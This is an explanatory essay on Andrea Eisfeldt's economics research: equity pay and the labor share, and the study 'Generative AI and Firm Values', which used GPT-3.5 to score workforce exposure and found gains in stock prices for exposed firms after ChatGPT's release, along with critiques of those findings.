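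The 98 percent figure is much less certain than it looks. It depends on an estimate of ρ that has a standard error of 0.19 and uses data only from 1980 to 2011. When Eisfeldt and colleagues extended the data back to 1960, the comparison between industries gave an estimate of −0.05, which is almost no complementarity and would imply a much lower percentage. They prefer the later period because equipment prices in their sample began to fall only around 1980, as information technology spread. That choice is reasonable, but it means the finding applies to that period rather than to skilled labor in general.

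The 98 percent figure also seems to conflict with the organization-capital model, in which shareholders lose value because key talent can threaten to leave. The two are compatible if employees' work would be worth about as much to another employer. Even so, *Human Capitalists* offers little evidence that firms use shares to pay employees much more than their work is worth.

### Is the income really missing?

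Giovanni Violante, one of Krusell's co-authors on the 2000 study, and Eric Zwick of the University of Chicago published comments on the chapter. Zwick was enthusiastic but pointed out that if equity pay already appears on employees' tax forms, the official statistics are missing less than the paper claims. After examining the tax rules and company filings, he concluded that much equity pay probably is missing, and that the paper's assumption about how much may be too low.

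However, a 2019 survey cited by Zwick gives some reason to think that the assumption of one-third in *Human Capitalists* is too high. In the survey, 80 percent of the Silicon Valley companies that grant options used the kind taxed only as capital gains, compared with 20 percent of public companies, and the paper's sample consists of public companies. Eisfeldt and colleagues also compare their estimate of $100 billion a year for manufacturing with the $55 billion a year in option income that tax forms recorded for the whole economy. But the $55 billion leaves out restricted stock units, which are promises of shares and, as Zwick explains, also appear on tax forms when they vest.

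Zwick also checked whether the totals were plausible. Returning labor's share of the corporate sector to its early-1980s level would have taken $556 billion in 2017, or 34 percent of corporate profits. Workers who owned 10 percent of companies would receive too little to account for all of that, but close to the 11 percent of profits needed to account for a third of it. The numbers are consistent, although Zwick took the 10 percent from the paper and applied it well beyond manufacturing.

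His other reservation, which is harder to answer, is that equity pay cannot explain why manufacturing has lost a large number of jobs. He wrote in his slides for the conference discussion, "No human capitalists at shuttered plants." He also points out that tax changes since the 1980s made shares more attractive as pay. This supports the view that shares replaced wages, but it means cheaper computers are not the only reason equity pay grew.

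Zwick has studied a similar problem among business owners. In *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, he and his co-authors attribute a third of the fall in the corporate labor share between 1978 and 2017 to the growth of firms whose profits are taxed as their owners' personal income. Many of these owners work in the business, so part of their profit is pay for their work. This correction can't simply be added to the earlier one, because the earlier one covers manufacturing, while this one covers the whole corporate sector and has most of its effect in services.

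In 2026, Zwick and Owen Zidar cited *Human Capitalists* to support their view that changes in the form of pay explain a substantial part of the decline in labor's share of income (Marginal Revolution, *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income*, 2026). The measured US labor share had just fallen to 54.1 percent, from 55.3 percent a year earlier (Scheid, 2026). Equity pay would have to grow far faster than it did in the manufacturing data to explain much of such a rapid fall.

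### Which firms pay in shares

*Equity Pay Beyond the C-Suite*, a working paper by Eisfeldt, Falato, Xiaolan and Dongryeol Lee, examines why some firms give ordinary employees much more equity than others. The differences are very persistent, and much of the variation is already present when firms enter the data. Firms that are short of cash have a reason to pay in shares, and firms also tend to follow their peers. The firms that pay the most in equity adjust their grants to offset changes in the share price.

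These firms tend to be younger and to add jobs faster afterwards. Equity pay may not cause that growth, since a young firm with good prospects may choose it to save cash for expansion. A firm that pays $1 million in shares instead of wages keeps $1 million in cash, much as if it had sold the shares to investors, so the paper treats equity pay as a financing decision as well as a pay decision. Chief executives' equity pay, by contrast, is much less persistent, and it is lower at younger firms and at firms that go on to add more jobs.

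Founders are the extreme case of workers who own much of their firm. In *Superstar Founders*, Eisfeldt and Yu Shi collected data on the holdings of founders who took companies public between 1996 and 2021. Founders with venture capital backing had larger companies at listing but owned less of them and were less wealthy. Ten years after listing, counting only the shares founders still held missed half their wealth, because it left out what they had made from shares they had sold. Founders also bought new shares below the market price, which contributed 5 percent of their wealth.

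## Generative AI, exposed workforces and stock prices

Generative AI is software that produces text, code and other content on request. If it can do part of the work of the key talent in Eisfeldt's earlier research, firms could become less dependent on them. A firm might need fewer of these employees, or each might produce more. Either change could raise the firm's value, but the employees would fare very differently in the two cases.

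In May 2023, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) circulated the first version of *Generative AI and Firm Values*. They reported that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, firms whose staff did work it could speed up gained in share price relative to other firms. They took no position on whether AI would replace those staff or help them. In a later version, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) argue that the gains came mainly from replacement. That version adds Bledi Taska as an author, though NBER's listing does not include Taska. The *Journal of Finance* has accepted the paper, according to the finance professor Sudheer Chava, who mentioned it in the Atlanta Fed conference session *Research Spotlight 2* (2026).

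### From tasks to firms

The US occupational database O*NET breaks 923 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Eisfeldt and her co-authors had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, score each task using written rules and two worked examples. A task scores 1 if ChatGPT alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It scores 0.5 if that would require extra software built on such a model, and 0 otherwise. The rules, adapted from earlier research on occupations, already listed what these models could do, so GPT-3.5 only had to match tasks to the list.

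Writing code for a website scored 1. The paralegal task of searching legal and public records scored 0.5, because the model could not look up current information by itself. Connecting an air conditioner to its refrigerant supply scored 0. In all, 14 percent of tasks scored 1 and 22 percent scored 0.5. The scoring took two days and cost $78, according to slides by Eisfeldt, Taska and colleagues (2025). On a sample of tasks, the model's scores agreed closely with those of research assistants.

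An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. If an occupation has 20 tasks, of which four score 1 and six score 0.5, its exposure is 7 / 20 = 0.35. A firm's exposure is the average across its occupations, weighted by the share of staff in each. Suppose half of a firm's staff are programmers (0.85), 30 percent are bookkeeping clerks (0.87) and 20 percent are steelworkers (0):

0.5 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.87 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.686

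Real companies employ a wider mix of people. Among the 100 largest in the US, IBM scored highest at 0.488 and Starbucks lowest at 0.119. IBM's score could mean that nearly half of its staff's tasks score 1 or that nearly all of them score 0.5, so these scores are not quite shares of tasks.

White-collar occupations have an average exposure of 0.40, compared with 0.09 for blue-collar and service occupations. Better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed, whereas computers and robots mostly took over routine and manual work. Exposure also differs a great deal between firms in the same industry, and industry explains only 31 percent of the variation between firms.

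The staffing figures come from LinkedIn and other online profiles as of March 2022, which probably overrepresent office workers. UPS scores 0.256, for example, which looks high for a company that mostly sorts and delivers parcels. Any such bias matters less for ranking firms than for judging how much of their work AI could speed up.

### Returns after the release of ChatGPT

Eisfeldt and her co-authors sorted firms into fifths by exposure and formed the Artificial-Minus-Human (AMH) portfolio, which buys the most exposed fifth and sells the least exposed. From November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, through December 14, the portfolio gained 0.45 percent a day, or about 5 percent over eleven trading days. After adjusting for market movements, the daily gain was 0.44 percent.

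The first version of the paper also gave a gain of over 9 percent for a longer period, from ChatGPT's release to March 31, 2023. Part of the additional gain came in early March, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. In the later version, the portfolio's returns outside the two-week window are not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the evidence for the 5 percent gain is stronger than for the 9 percent.

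The result depends heavily on the firms at the two ends of the exposure ranking. The least exposed fifth lost 0.23 percent a day relative to the market, which accounts for slightly more than half of the gap, while the most exposed fifth gained 0.21 percent. Returns did not rise steadily with exposure, because the second most exposed fifth did worse than the middle one.

In a separate analysis of individual firms, a firm one standard deviation more exposed than another gained 1.7 percentage points more over the period. That calculation uses a standard deviation of 0.078, but the paper's summary statistics give 0.066 for the firms in the stock-return sample. With 0.066, the difference would be 1.4 points, and the other firm-level effects that use 0.078 would also shrink by about 15 percent.

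### Technology firms, AI products and data

Many exposed firms also sell AI or the equipment it runs on. Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train AI models, has an exposure score of 0.468, and its shares could have risen because investors expected it to sell more chips. Eisfeldt and her co-authors therefore removed the information and professional-services sectors. After adjusting for five common patterns in stock returns, the daily gain was 0.38 percent without those sectors and 0.35 percent with them. When they compared firms only within industries, dividing them by exposure into thirds instead of fifths, the daily gain was 0.30 or 0.23 percent, depending on how they defined an industry.

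They also measured each firm's involvement in AI products using GPT's reading of its annual report, a count of AI terms in the report, a Goldman Sachs list of companies likely to benefit from AI, and the share of staff with AI skills. Within industries, an increase of one standard deviation in workforce exposure was associated with a gain of 2.2 percentage points before they controlled for these measures and 1.4 points afterwards. Workforce exposure still mattered, but AI products may account for more than a third of its apparent effect. Some of the drop from 2.2 to 1.4 points may instead reflect the smaller sample of firms with all four measures.

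The gains also depended on a firm's data. A company that wants a chatbot to answer customers, for instance, can train it on records of past conversations. Eisfeldt and her co-authors had GPT score each firm's annual report from 0 to 3 for evidence of useful data. Workforce exposure had no measurable effect on returns at firms that scored 0, but at firms that scored 2, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with returns about 3 percentage points higher. A second measure, based on how many staff manage data, showed a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that proprietary data help established firms keep the gains from AI, because a new competitor can buy the same software but not the same records.

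That advantage may not last. Chava pointed out at the Atlanta Fed session that many of the data-rich companies that investors had expected to benefit from AI lost value in February and March 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released tools that competed with them. Data may help a firm use AI, but they don't protect it from AI companies that sell a substitute for its product.

### The core-task test

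To find out whether AI was replacing workers or helping them, Eisfeldt and her co-authors used O*NET's division between core tasks, which are central to an occupation, and supplemental tasks, which are secondary. Correcting errors is a core task for a proofreader, while preparing maintenance manuals is a supplemental task for an architect, who could design more buildings if AI helped with the manuals. They expected demand to fall for workers whose core tasks AI could do, and to stay steady or rise for those it could help only with supplemental tasks.

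Job postings through August 2023 fit this prediction. After ChatGPT's release, postings fell by about 8 percent more in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than another. This extra decline was an estimated 14 percent for occupations exposed only through core tasks, but postings rose by about 8 percent for those exposed only through supplemental tasks. The pattern was similar across occupations within the same firm in the same month, so layoffs at struggling technology companies can't explain all of it.

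They then looked at how many postings each firm had for the most exposed third of occupations. With s as the share of a firm's exposure that comes from supplemental tasks, the estimated effect of exposure is

−3.038 + 8.100 × s

The effect reaches zero when s is about 0.38 (3.038 / 8.100). This is a rough estimate, because the 8.100 is barely significant at the 5 percent level. For the average firm, s is 0.205 and the effect is −1.38, or about 11 percent fewer postings for each standard deviation of exposure. Nine in ten firms have an s of 0.292 or less, so exposure reduces postings at nearly all firms. Employment in these occupations fell much less than postings, by 0.6 percent per standard deviation through December 2023.

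The stock-price results are harder to reconcile with the theory, which implies that when AI makes workers more productive by taking over supplemental tasks, their employer should gain too. In *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"* (2025), the finance economist Olivier Dessaint showed that the paper's estimates imply the opposite. The effect of exposure on a firm's return is 0.380 − 1.937 × s, where s is the share of exposure that is supplemental. If all the exposure is supplemental, the effect is strongly negative, at −1.557.

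Typical firms are not close to that extreme, but the effect already reaches zero when s is just under 0.20, about the level for the average firm. Taken literally, the equation means that exposure added nothing to the value of roughly half the firms, or reduced it. The estimates give large companies more weight, so they may describe small ones poorly. Competition could also pass the gains on to customers or workers, but that would more easily explain a zero effect than a loss.

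Dessaint also asked whether the exposure measure inherently favors replacement. It counts a task as exposed if AI can produce the same result in half the time, so it captures labor savings but would miss a tool that produces a much better result without saving the worker any time. The core-task test can compare different kinds of time saving, but it can't correct for benefits the scores leave out.

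### Profits and the two-week window

If investors were right, exposed firms should have become more profitable. After the release, analysts raised their forecasts of 2023 earnings by an extra 11 cents a share, or 2.6 percent, for each standard deviation of exposure. Quarterly gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of goods sold, rose by an extra 0.13 percent of assets through September 2024, a small but noticeable increase compared with the average of 5.8 percent. Revenue did not change significantly, so Eisfeldt and her co-authors conclude that exposed firms gained by cutting costs.

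Gross profit is an imperfect measure of those savings because accountants calculate it before subtracting overhead, which includes the salaries of many of the office staff whose work AI could do. Savings on customer support or programming can appear in gross profit at some firms, but savings on head-office clerks usually do not. The problem with the forecasts is that the gain in firm value Eisfeldt and her co-authors estimated from them, 6.7 percent per standard deviation, is about four times the gain in share prices.

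Other important news also came out during those two weeks. On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell indicated that interest-rate increases could slow as early as December. On December 13, the government reported lower inflation than economists had expected. News like this tends to help companies whose profits lie far in the future, which include many exposed firms. The adjustment for five patterns in stock returns should remove some of this effect, and it reduces the daily gain from 0.44 to 0.35 percent. But eleven days provide little data for separating the effect of ChatGPT from everything else that moved prices.

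In a 2025 conference discussion, also titled *Generative AI and Firm Values*, the finance economist Paul Whelan asked whether prices rose because investors expected higher profits or because they accepted a lower return. Suppose investors require an 8 percent return from a firm that will earn $8 a year forever, so it is worth $100. Its value rises to $105 if they expect yearly profits of $8.40 instead, or if they accept a return of about 7.6 percent. The analysts' forecasts support the first explanation but don't rule out the second.

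Whelan recommended studying more events and acknowledging the limits of the data so far. GPT-4's release was an obvious candidate, and the AMH portfolio rose before it. However, people knew the model was coming, so there was no single day on which investors learned about it. The AMH result is good evidence that investors revalued firms according to the work their staff do, but weaker evidence of how much ChatGPT alone added to those firms' value.

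### How well the scores have aged

The scores describe what AI could do in early 2023. That makes them suitable for studying how investors reacted to ChatGPT, but a poor guide to which firms are exposed now. The paralegal's search scored 0.5 because the model could not look up current information, which AI products now do routinely. Schubert told the Atlanta Fed conference that any such estimate goes out of date almost immediately. He pointed in particular to AI agents, which can plan and carry out a long series of steps.

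The scores have had some success at predicting which firms would use the technology. Schubert found that by the end of 2024, firms with higher exposure were much more likely to mention generative AI skills in their job postings. Exposure was more likely to lead to use at firms that already had many technically skilled workers. He said most researchers had so far found relatively small effects on employment, possibly because gains in some jobs offset losses in others.

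*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measures a company's exposure by how closely its share price moves with growth in worldwide AI use. It tracks that growth with data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many AI models. Retail has the most positive exposure on this measure, whereas Eisfeldt's measure ranks Walmart and Target near the bottom of the largest companies. A long-short portfolio based on the newer measure earned about 0.6 percent a week.

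Both rankings could be right. Shop workers do little that a chatbot could take over, but retailers may benefit from AI in other ways, such as advertising or online sales. The newer measure captures any link between a firm's share price and AI use, including coincidental ones. Eisfeldt's measure covers only workforce exposure, but it gives a clear reason why AI should affect a particular firm.

### AI as a research tool

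Eisfeldt and Schubert's *Generative AI and Finance* (2025), published in the *Annual Review of Financial Economics*, also reviews what AI can do for finance researchers. It finds that financial occupations are highly exposed to AI, surveys research on firm values, and gives practical advice on using the tools. UCLA Anderson Review reported that the applications in an earlier draft include simulating people's survey answers and generating new hypotheses from existing findings.

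Other methods in the article help researchers work with large amounts of text. Classification assigns each document to a category, as GPT-3.5 did with the O*NET tasks. Embeddings turn passages into lists of numbers so that a computer can find those with similar meanings. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model, so the model relies less on its training data.

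These methods make possible studies that would once have needed a large team of assistants, but researchers still have to check the results. In one of Chava's own studies, language models sometimes invented figures when he asked for companies' revenues. As a safeguard in the exposure study, GPT gave a short reason for every score, and people could compare its scores with their own.

### Who gains from AI

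In May 2026, Eisfeldt argued that human direction and oversight of AI would become a scarce and well-paid bottleneck. If AI can draft a hundred contracts a day and a lawyer can check only ten, the lawyer's time limits how many the firm can use, and firms will compete for good lawyers. She also worried about how the gains would be distributed and how quickly the technology was spreading.

Schubert made a similar argument at the Atlanta Fed conference. He expects people to spend more time choosing questions, preparing data for AI and checking its results. UCLA had recently held a conference for papers written with AI, and he said experienced researchers produced better papers.

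The same conference also provided evidence against the idea. The organizers used AI to review the papers, and its scores predicted the average opinion of the human reviewers better than any single reviewer's did. If AI can do much of the checking, human oversight may not stay scarce. Pay could also fall if many displaced professionals compete for the remaining work. Chava added that people often accept AI's answers without checking them. Firms that do this will not pay much for oversight, even if they need it.

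Eisfeldt and her co-authors conclude that shareholders gained more from ChatGPT's release than workers did, since exposed firms rose in value while demand for exposed workers fell. They say policymakers may have to deal with the effects on jobs and wages. *Human Capitalists* showed that some of those workers own shares in their employers, so they may recover part of what they lose in pay. Workers who sell their shares or were never paid in equity would not have this offset.

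Eisfeldt does not appear to have taken a public position on AI safety or on specific AI regulations. She did not answer the Kent Clark Center's poll on AI and financial risk, but that does not indicate a view.
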